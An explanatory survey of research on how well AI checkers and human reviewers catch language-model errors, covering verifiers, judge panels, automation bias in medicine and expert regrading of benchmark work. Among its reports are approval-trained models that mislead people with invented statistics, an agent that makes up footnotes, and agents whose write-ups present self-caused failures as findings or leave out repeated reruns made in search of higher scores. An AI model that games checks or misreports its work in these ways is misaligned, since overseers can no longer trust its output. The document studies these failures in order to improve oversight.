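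AI checkers in other studies also tend to accept too much. Gupta and Joshi describe one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of right ones. But another checker accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers, which researchers had made by corrupting text, and rejected 39.2% of right ones. An organisation could use a checker like that to catch more errors, if it can redo or defend the good work the checker rejects.

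The table suggests that Zhou and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to the performance of the best checkers now available. Qwen2.5-72B, which caught 17% of Qwen3-32B's errors in their experiment, caught a similar share of the wrong steps in the table, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about five times as many. GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o, did no better than Qwen2.5-72B. An organisation's detection rate could well fall sharply if it keeps an old checker while its generators improve, but it might not if the organisation upgrades both.

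More time to reason also helped. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120B scored 75 on the harmonic mean, compared with 61 at its lowest. But a majority vote among as many as 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than a single verdict. Voting can remove random errors, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Errors from the strongest models

Pandit and colleagues also found that a weaker model's errors were easier to catch. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each check solutions from all three models. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest solver, with 4 of its 72 solutions entirely correct. Each checker caught a larger share of the errors in its solutions than in those of the other two models.

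The order didn't follow ability exactly, though, because GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro but its errors were easier to catch. The comparison was less controlled than Zhou and colleagues', since the three models' errors came from partly different problems. It supports a difference in detection between the weakest model and the other two, but not a steady decline with every improvement.

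When the models checked their own solutions, they usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a checker can match the solver's score without catching any errors. If 58% of a solution's steps are right, a checker that accepts every step will agree with the experts on 58% of them. To score higher than the solver, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

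### Comparisons with experts

Human experts would be a better benchmark for an AI checker than the solver it checks. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five sets of long answers in which experts had identified the errors. The sets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict logical grammar. The Lojban set also includes some law and surgery questions. Five models judged whether the answers were flawed and tried to identify the flaws.

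On a set of medical questions, almost all the models did better than a clinician working alone. The clinician accepted 92% of the right answers but caught only 44% of the 160 wrong ones, leaning towards acceptance much as the AI checkers did. The wrong answers were real mistakes by GPT-4, on questions that the researchers had mostly chosen because GPT-4 got them wrong. Recchia and colleagues note that several clinicians working together might have done better. The researchers also left out 97 questions on which neither of two clinicians had agreed with the official answer.

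On Lojban, the expert caught 87% of the wrong sentences and did much better than every model. A model can apparently match professionals at finding errors in one field and do far worse than them in another, so a law firm or hospital may not learn much from its performance on mathematics.

The models were also better at recognizing that a solution contained an error than at identifying the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the leading models at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but much worse at identifying the flaw. Rejecting a solution without explaining the flaw is less useful to someone who has to correct the work, and the rejection may be right for the wrong reason. Arguments that reached the right conclusion through bad reasoning were especially difficult. On a set of such arguments about computer programs, even the expert baseline scored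 only 26% for identifying the flaws.

*FindTheFlaws* doesn't test whether better generators make subtler errors. In the mathematics and science sets and the faulty programs, GPT-4 inserted the flaws on request, and researchers or experts edited many of them. Planted flaws are useful because their location is known, but they may differ from the mistakes a model makes without being asked to.

### Checking one's own errors

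Organisations often use the same model to generate output and check it, which may make the model's errors especially hard to catch. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average.

A high acceptance rate could just mean that a model is too lenient with all answers. Jin and colleagues therefore had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written each one. Their statistical analysis adjusted for differences in how lenient the checkers were and how convincing each generator's errors were. All six checkers were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. The odds of acceptance, meaning the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, were 2.3 to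 8.5 times as high for a checker's own errors. If a checker accepts half of a comparable set of errors from other models, an odds ratio of 2.3 means that it accepts about 70% of its own, and 8.5 means about 89%.

Seeing a proposed answer might lead a model to agree with it, so Jin and colleagues also had the models solve the problems again without seeing their first answers. Models that had been wrong the first time gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases.

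Repeated checking also failed to remove most of the mistakes. When the models used their own verdicts as feedback over five rounds, between 67% and 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up both wrong and accepted. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

These models were small, and checking medical images may be unusually hard. But in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency to accept answers in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, on general-knowledge questions. It confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so roughly 17 in every 100 of its answers were wrong but confirmed.

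Gemma was better at recognising wrong answers supplied by the researchers, even plausible ones, than its own. Self-checking still helped somewhat, with Gemma's accuracy rising from 75.5% to 79.2% when it could answer again. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged, compared with 27% of those it had confirmed.

A model's own errors aren't always the hardest for it to catch. In Pandit and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 caught a larger share of its own wrong steps than of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but Gemini was worst at catching its own.

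### Similar models as checkers

Using a different model may not help much if it makes similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two accurate models will often both be right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A simple measure of similarity is

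(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, the result is 0.5. The paper's own measure extends this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each option.

Nine models judged 39 models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The similar models were often more accurate, which explains part of this correlation. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

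This could also explain part of Zhou and colleagues' main result. Qwen2.5-72B, the checker that caught only 17% of Qwen3-32B's errors, is an earlier model from the same family, while the 68% figure was for errors from a Llama model. If a checker solves a problem itself and makes the same mistake as the generator, it will accept the wrong answer, even if the mistake would be obvious to someone else. Family relationship can't explain the whole pattern, because checkers from other families also caught fewer of the stronger generators' errors. But Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies tend to share wrong answers too, so subtler errors and shared errors could both contribute.

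A more careful checker should help if the errors are subtle. If the checker shares the generator's mistakes, a different kind of checker may be better, even one that is less capable overall.

### Panels of checkers

A panel of models is supposed to provide this variety. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well nine models from seven families could tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and treated the most common label as correct.

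The size of a panel exaggerates how much information it provides when its members make the same mistakes. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effective independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation φ between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges provided about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The human labellers provided 5.8 effective votes.

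All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best single model 84.2%, because the weaker models often outvoted it.

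Items that are hard for everyone would produce some shared errors. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, and found that it explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or about 14% with a finer division of difficulty. But two thirds of the items had medium or high human disagreement, and on some of these the models' answer may have been a reasonable minority view. The panel's models also dated from 2024 and 2025, so the limit of two effective votes may not apply to newer ones.

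Other voting rules may recover some of the lost information. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that methods that assume independent judges can give wrong answers with high confidence, and proposes weighting votes by how the judges' errors are related. In Kohli's tests, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 models as judges and also found that the individual judges' low error detection rates limited what any vote could achieve.

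A checker may do better if it has to look for specific evidence. Jin and colleagues had a model solve the problem again without seeing its original answer and, if the two answers disagreed, identify a visible feature of the image that would distinguish them. The model then looked for that feature in a fresh session, without seeing either answer, and kept the original only if the observation supported it. In an early version, this overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones. The final method reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that judged the problem without relying on the proposed answer. Because the method needs two different answers, it can't catch an error that the model repeats.

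## Experiments with people as checkers

A person who checks AI output can look things up, ask a colleague or run the code, but often has little time and may already trust the model. Two 2024 studies tested how well people catch language models' errors. One examined what happened as models stopped refusing questions, and the other examined whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing.

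### From refusals to wrong answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024; a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who tested AI checkers) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM. Each family included raw models and later versions that developers had adjusted to follow instructions, often with human feedback. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, answered geography and science questions, and reformatted information such as timetables. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers.

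They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasions and text that didn't address the question. The adjusted models gave more correct answers than the raw ones, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. So in many cases where a raw model had visibly failed to answer, an adjusted model gave a wrong answer with no sign that it was wrong.

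A model that avoids fewer questions can produce more undetected errors even if no single error becomes harder to detect. In an invented example, a raw model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong. Its successor answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, but if readers accept 30% of wrong answers from either model, undetected errors also rise, from 6 to 10.5 per 100 questions.

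Users could cope with more wrong answers if models gave them only on questions that looked hard. The models failed more often on questions that people expected to be difficult, but they also failed on some of the easiest. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5-turbo were mainly on medium and hard questions. A user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers has little reason to check its answer to "Add 3913 and 92", but the model might still get such a sum wrong.

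In a separate survey, people, most of them without special expertise, judged models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They typically mistook wrong answers for right ones 10% to 40% of the time, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*. Such mistakes were rare only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. People could tell which questions were hard, but they still accepted many wrong answers to them.

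Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues break these mistakes down by question difficulty, not by model. Their results show that newer models gave more wrong answers that could pass for right ones, but not that a reader would miss a larger share of GPT-4's wrong answers than of GPT-3's. They also left out models that use external tools or reason at length, as leading models now do, and say that such models may behave differently.

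The study also found that adjusted models respond more consistently to different wordings of a question but are still unstable in some areas. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) followed this up by comparing ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that also tests variations of each instruction. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5's score fell from 96.0% to 88.0% and Qwen3-32B's from 83.1% to 40.0%. Someone who checks one result and then changes a detail of the instruction can't assume that the next result will be as good, although the risk is much smaller with the stronger model.

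### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval training makes errors more convincing. In this training, a reward model usually predicts people's ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues trained a small language model this way and compared its answers before and after training. They also trained a small programming model with a simpler reward.

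In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers each had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. A pilot study had found that people wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

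After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the models were hardly more accurate. The false acceptance rate rose in all three versions of the experiment.

| Task and reward | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
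| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The paper's abstract gives the main increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted 50% to 62% more of the wrong outputs than before. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Accuracy was almost unchanged, so people accepted more errors in total. To prevent that, training would have had to cut the number of errors by 33% to 38%.

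The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test the student wrote, while the earlier model's usually failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. In the reading task, the earlier model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations.

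In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for this experiment. During training, the program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model didn't see the passage. Under these conditions, the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly and could raise its reward only by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

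They then gave both models the full passages, used the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though they still didn't see the reward rise while accuracy fell. The original result therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text.

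This was a partial replication, because Chandna and colleagues corrected only the version with the general reward model and didn't have people judge the new answers. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They defend the hidden passages as a realistic imitation of reviewers who have no time to read long sources, and say that many companies also have to shorten their training texts.

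People still accepted wrong answers from those models more often. But the reading result is weak evidence about ordinary training, because a competent developer would normally let the model see the text it is asked about. The programming result is stronger evidence, though passing two simple tests is also a crude reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The quality of the grading may therefore matter more than the use of reinforcement learning.

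An experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports part of their claim. Training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). The experiment shows that approval and misleading language can rise together, but it doesn't show how many more errors readers miss as a result.

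### Which errors people miss

For *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a scene with a picture. The researchers had left some explanations intact and edited others to remove a step, add a contradiction or invent a detail. Readers flagged 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the intact explanations, so some readers who flagged an explanation with a missing step may have been objecting to something else.

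The odds that a reader would flag an explanation were about 39% lower when it used confident words such as "clearly" and "definitely" than when its tone was neutral. If half of readers would notice a flaw when the wording was neutral, about 38% would notice it when the wording was confident. The tone made no measurable difference to how much people agreed with the judgement or said they trusted the system, so asking them about their trust wouldn't have revealed the problem.

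Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unedited explanations of six AI models. This matters for the selection argument because training that removed contradictions and inventions but left omissions would lower the detection rate from nearly 70% towards 40%, even if readers were just as careful. AI checkers are also worse at noticing omissions, so adding one might not help much. However, people can reasonably disagree about which steps a moral argument needs, and a missing term in a tax calculation may be easier to notice, at least for an accountant.

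Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, suggest another reason why people miss AI errors. Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes come at seemingly random times and without any admission of ignorance, so habits for catching human mistakes work poorly on them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that human expectations of difficulty do predict where models fail, so the mistakes are not entirely random. But the errors that remain on easy questions fit the argument, because a busy reader is least likely to check those answers.

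### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

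When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience therefore helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even very experienced radiologists then rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly.

These falls overstate the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion, because correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists on the other mammograms. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and a product that was wrong 30% of the time would be much worse than those in clinical use. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it doesn't provide a miss rate for an ordinary clinic.

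An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes did compare the same readers with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The lack of a mark seems to have reassured the readers, even though the AI had made no false statement for them to challenge. This resembles the difficulty with missing steps in explanations. However, the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

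People may not defer to AI systems more than to human experts. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Comparing AI advice only with unaided work could therefore exaggerate how unusual the problem is, since a mistaken colleague's advice may also be worse than none.

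*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews further evidence that bad advice does harm. In a simulated diagnostic study, 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with none. Non-specialists and junior trainees were more likely to agree with wrong outputs. People also deferred more when an output was harder to verify, so automation bias could get worse as people give models more difficult work, even if the models' style stays the same.

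### Doctors with wrong advice from language models

More recent trials have used actual language models. In one that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to receive advice with serious errors in three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the others. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which didn't prevent the harm. The course may still have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group to test this.

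How a model presents its advice can also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. The last column of the table is the product of the first two and estimates how often a wrong diagnosis got through.

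| Format of the advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis wrong | Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 25% | 25–31% | 6–8% |
| Ranked list of five | 35% | 63–80% | 22–28% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 30% | 6% |

The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong. The ranked list did worst, although doctors commonly compare several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, but they also received better advice than radiologists given the other formats. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Radiologists also followed a given wrong diagnosis about as often with the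 steps as without them, so the steps didn't clearly make it easier to reject.

A radiologist who gives the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 may have made the mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them. When its top suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if it was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden.

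Most of the matches would therefore probably have occurred anyway. The remaining 17-point difference suggests some over-reliance, but a gap at least that large would arise about 9% of the time by chance. The 38.8% is also a problem for human checking. People can share blind spots with a model, just as two models can, and a doctor who would make the same mistake as the assistant can't be expected to catch it.

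The assistant still helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations in which at least one was right rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with the assistant. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the unaided doctors weren't allowed to look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

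Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians benefited so little. If they rejected correct suggestions rather than accepting wrong ones, making them more suspicious would have lowered their scores further.

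### When errors are rare

People in all these experiments saw far more errors than a good model would make in ordinary use. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main mammography cases, in half of the written cases with planted errors, and in 20% to 35% of the radiology cases. People miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer (the low-prevalence effect), which suggests that detection could be worse in practice.

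None of these trials varied the error rate while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how quickly detection falls as AI errors become rarer. An experiment could test this by giving several groups the same wrong outputs, mixed with different numbers of right ones. It would need many more items per person than the trials above, because with an error rate of 1%, someone who judged 50 outputs would usually see no errors.

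A lower error rate still limits how many errors checkers can miss. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating in 54.5% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Since 30% of suggestions were wrong, that is about 16 such ratings per 100 cases. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong, the radiologists could give no more than 2 such ratings per 100 cases, even if they accepted every suggestion.

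A Swedish trial in Sánchez's review measured the net effect in real screening by randomly assigning almost 106,000 women to AI-supported mammography or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers found between screenings, which include those that the readers missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). Some readers may well have overlooked cancers because the AI didn't mark them, but the extra cancers they found with its help outnumbered any they missed this way. The system was a specialised image reader, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that writes medical advice.

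Long use of AI could also weaken the skills that checking requires. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies during the three months before AI was introduced. The rate for unassisted colonoscopies was 22.4% in the three months afterwards. Sánchez calls this an early signal, since the patients or the season could explain some of the difference. If the decline is real, a hospital can't assume that its specialists will stay as good at catching the AI's errors after years of working with it.

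### Ways to help people check

A model can help human checkers by pointing out possible errors. OpenAI's CriticGPT, for example, writes critiques of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports that evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms, so they seem to have contributed mainly by filtering those out.

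Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such assistance hasn't tested it on especially misleading errors. They tried another aid, a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on incorrect programs from Wen and colleagues' own approval-trained model. A critique tool that performs well on ordinary bugs could fail in the same way, so organisations should test such tools on the kinds of error their reviewers currently miss.

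Another approach is to train models to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to solve school mathematics problems so that a weaker model could verify its solutions. People working under a time limit also became more accurate at checking these solutions as training went on. Rewarding correct answers alone could make the solutions harder to follow. The researchers also trained a "sneaky" version of the model to write convincing wrong solutions, and people became worse at judging those. Whether training makes answers easier to check therefore depends on what the developer rewards. School mathematics problems are also much simpler to verify than most professional work.

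Sánchez hypothesizes that the form of an answer may explain why AI help works better in some medical tasks than others. He suggests that a radiologist can easily check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked area, while checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. However, a mark helps the radiologist check only what the AI found, not what it missed.

More time should help when people have to consult a source. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had settled the official answers to the reading questions in Wen and colleagues' experiment, while people with three minutes often failed. But the experiment didn't test a longer limit, so we can't tell from it how much extra time would help or how it would affect false alarms. In *Critical or Compliant?*, detection rates stayed about the same when the researchers excluded people who had answered quickly,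 so extra time may do little for readers who don't know what is missing.

Expertise has a clearer benefit. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and were no less accurate when the suggestion was right. But they still failed to resist more than half of the wrong suggestions. The clinician in Recchia and colleagues' test also missed more than half of GPT-4's wrong answers. So a specialist checking AI output may not catch most of the errors.

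The order of work might matter too. Liu and colleagues recommend supervision in which trainee doctors explain their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. A wrong suggestion then can't influence their first judgement, though it may still persuade them to change it. An organisation that records both judgements could measure how often people abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and how often they do the reverse. This would take up some of the time that the AI was supposed to save, because someone would have to diagnose every case from the beginning.

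## Expert regrading of work that automatic tests had scored

A benchmark's grader can pass work that an expert would reject, or fail work that an expert would accept, even when it has an official answer or a set of tests to check against. To measure how often this happens, researchers have asked experts to regrade work that a program had already scored. They have also asked experts to grade tasks that no program can score, and compared the results with the models' rankings on the usual benchmarks.

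### Work judged by an employer's standard

Epoch AI has tested models on work that its own staff do. In the first round of its Automation Reports, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context that a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch's researchers then graded the results by hand, using rubrics that describe what they expect of an employee.

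*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. This doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job, because they may have met mainly the easier items, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples.

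Some of the failures would be obvious to any editor. For example, when asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

Another failure was much harder to see. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models and report the results. It set too low a token budget (the limit on how much text each model could produce in a run), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own set-up had caused them.

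A mistake like this can reverse the result of a study. In an invented example, a strong model that reasons at length finishes only 60% of its runs and gets 95% of those right, while a weaker model finishes all of its runs and gets 65% right. If blank runs count as failures, the strong model scores 57% and the weak one 65%. Anyone looking at the raw results would easily notice the blank answers, but someone reading only the write-up would have to ask about the experiment's settings to find the cause. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have passed the study.

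*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. The two at the top of Epoch's capability index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on the index, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. A month earlier, the previous versions had tied on the work tasks, while Mantell and Stewart put GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead on the index, at 169 to 166. An employer with work like Epoch's couldn't have predicted the 17-point gap from the index.

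Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Jin and colleagues similarly found that small medical models were especially likely to accept their own errors. A company that lets a model choose between its own draft and an employee's may therefore end up with the worse one.

Eleven tasks is a small sample. A model that succeeds on 24% of a kind of work will fail 11 randomly chosen tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so failing every task in October was compatible with a fair amount of success on similar work. The tasks were also not chosen at random. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and now partly automates that step. If the testers drop tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look further from the standard than they are across the whole job.

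The standard was also Epoch's own. In the November round, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, which might have satisfied a company that would have hired a contractor for that job.

### Work that looks finished

An earlier trial at Epoch AI better shows how such errors look to the person receiving the work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own job.

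The first task was to rebuild the web page for an economic model that has more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working page with graphs and controls, but many of the page's predictions were far from those of the real model. For instance, its growth in world output was much too low. Ho could see this because he had the official version to compare it with. A visitor with only the copy would have had little reason to doubt the curves.

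In the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article about a survey of AI forecasts. Ho thought the article looked fine on the surface, but he found unsupported explanations, inaccuracies and stilted writing. After he gave the model two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in all, some problems were gone but new ones had appeared. In the end he preferred to rewrite the article from scratch. In the third task, ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of an article onto a publishing platform, but left out some of the footnotes and made up the rest.

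Ho knew that an AI had done the work, and his complaints about style are partly a matter of taste. But any grader would count the wrong growth figures and invented footnotes as errors. He also spent only 30 to 60 minutes getting the agents to do each task, so a more patient user might have got better results.

Scores can also mislead when models grade their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a training technique. Epoch's researchers compared the results with a recent technique devised by people. When the models struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely.

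This can make a useless technique look good. If a technique has no effect and its scores vary around the baseline in a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline. Claude's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of its measurements, and GPT's didn't mention them. On a generous assessment, GPT's technique achieved 35% of the improvement that the human technique did. That fell to 15% once the reviewers excluded gains outside the task's rules and allowed for the technique's slower training. Claude's technique achieved no improvement.

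Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. They described the techniques in detail but left out that the techniques did little, or that other researchers had already published them. Omissions were also the flaw readers missed most often in *Critical or Compliant?*. Unlike those readers, the reviewers here could look through the models' records of their reasoning, where Claude had described its reruns as fishing for better results. Someone with only the finished paper would have had to repeat the experiment.

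### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a more direct comparison, because experts can review the same code that automatic tests have already scored. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a model reads a report of a fault and changes the project's code. Its patch (the set of changes) succeeds if it passes tests that the model hasn't seen.

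In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 problems from three projects. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The automatic tests had passed 265 of the patches, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

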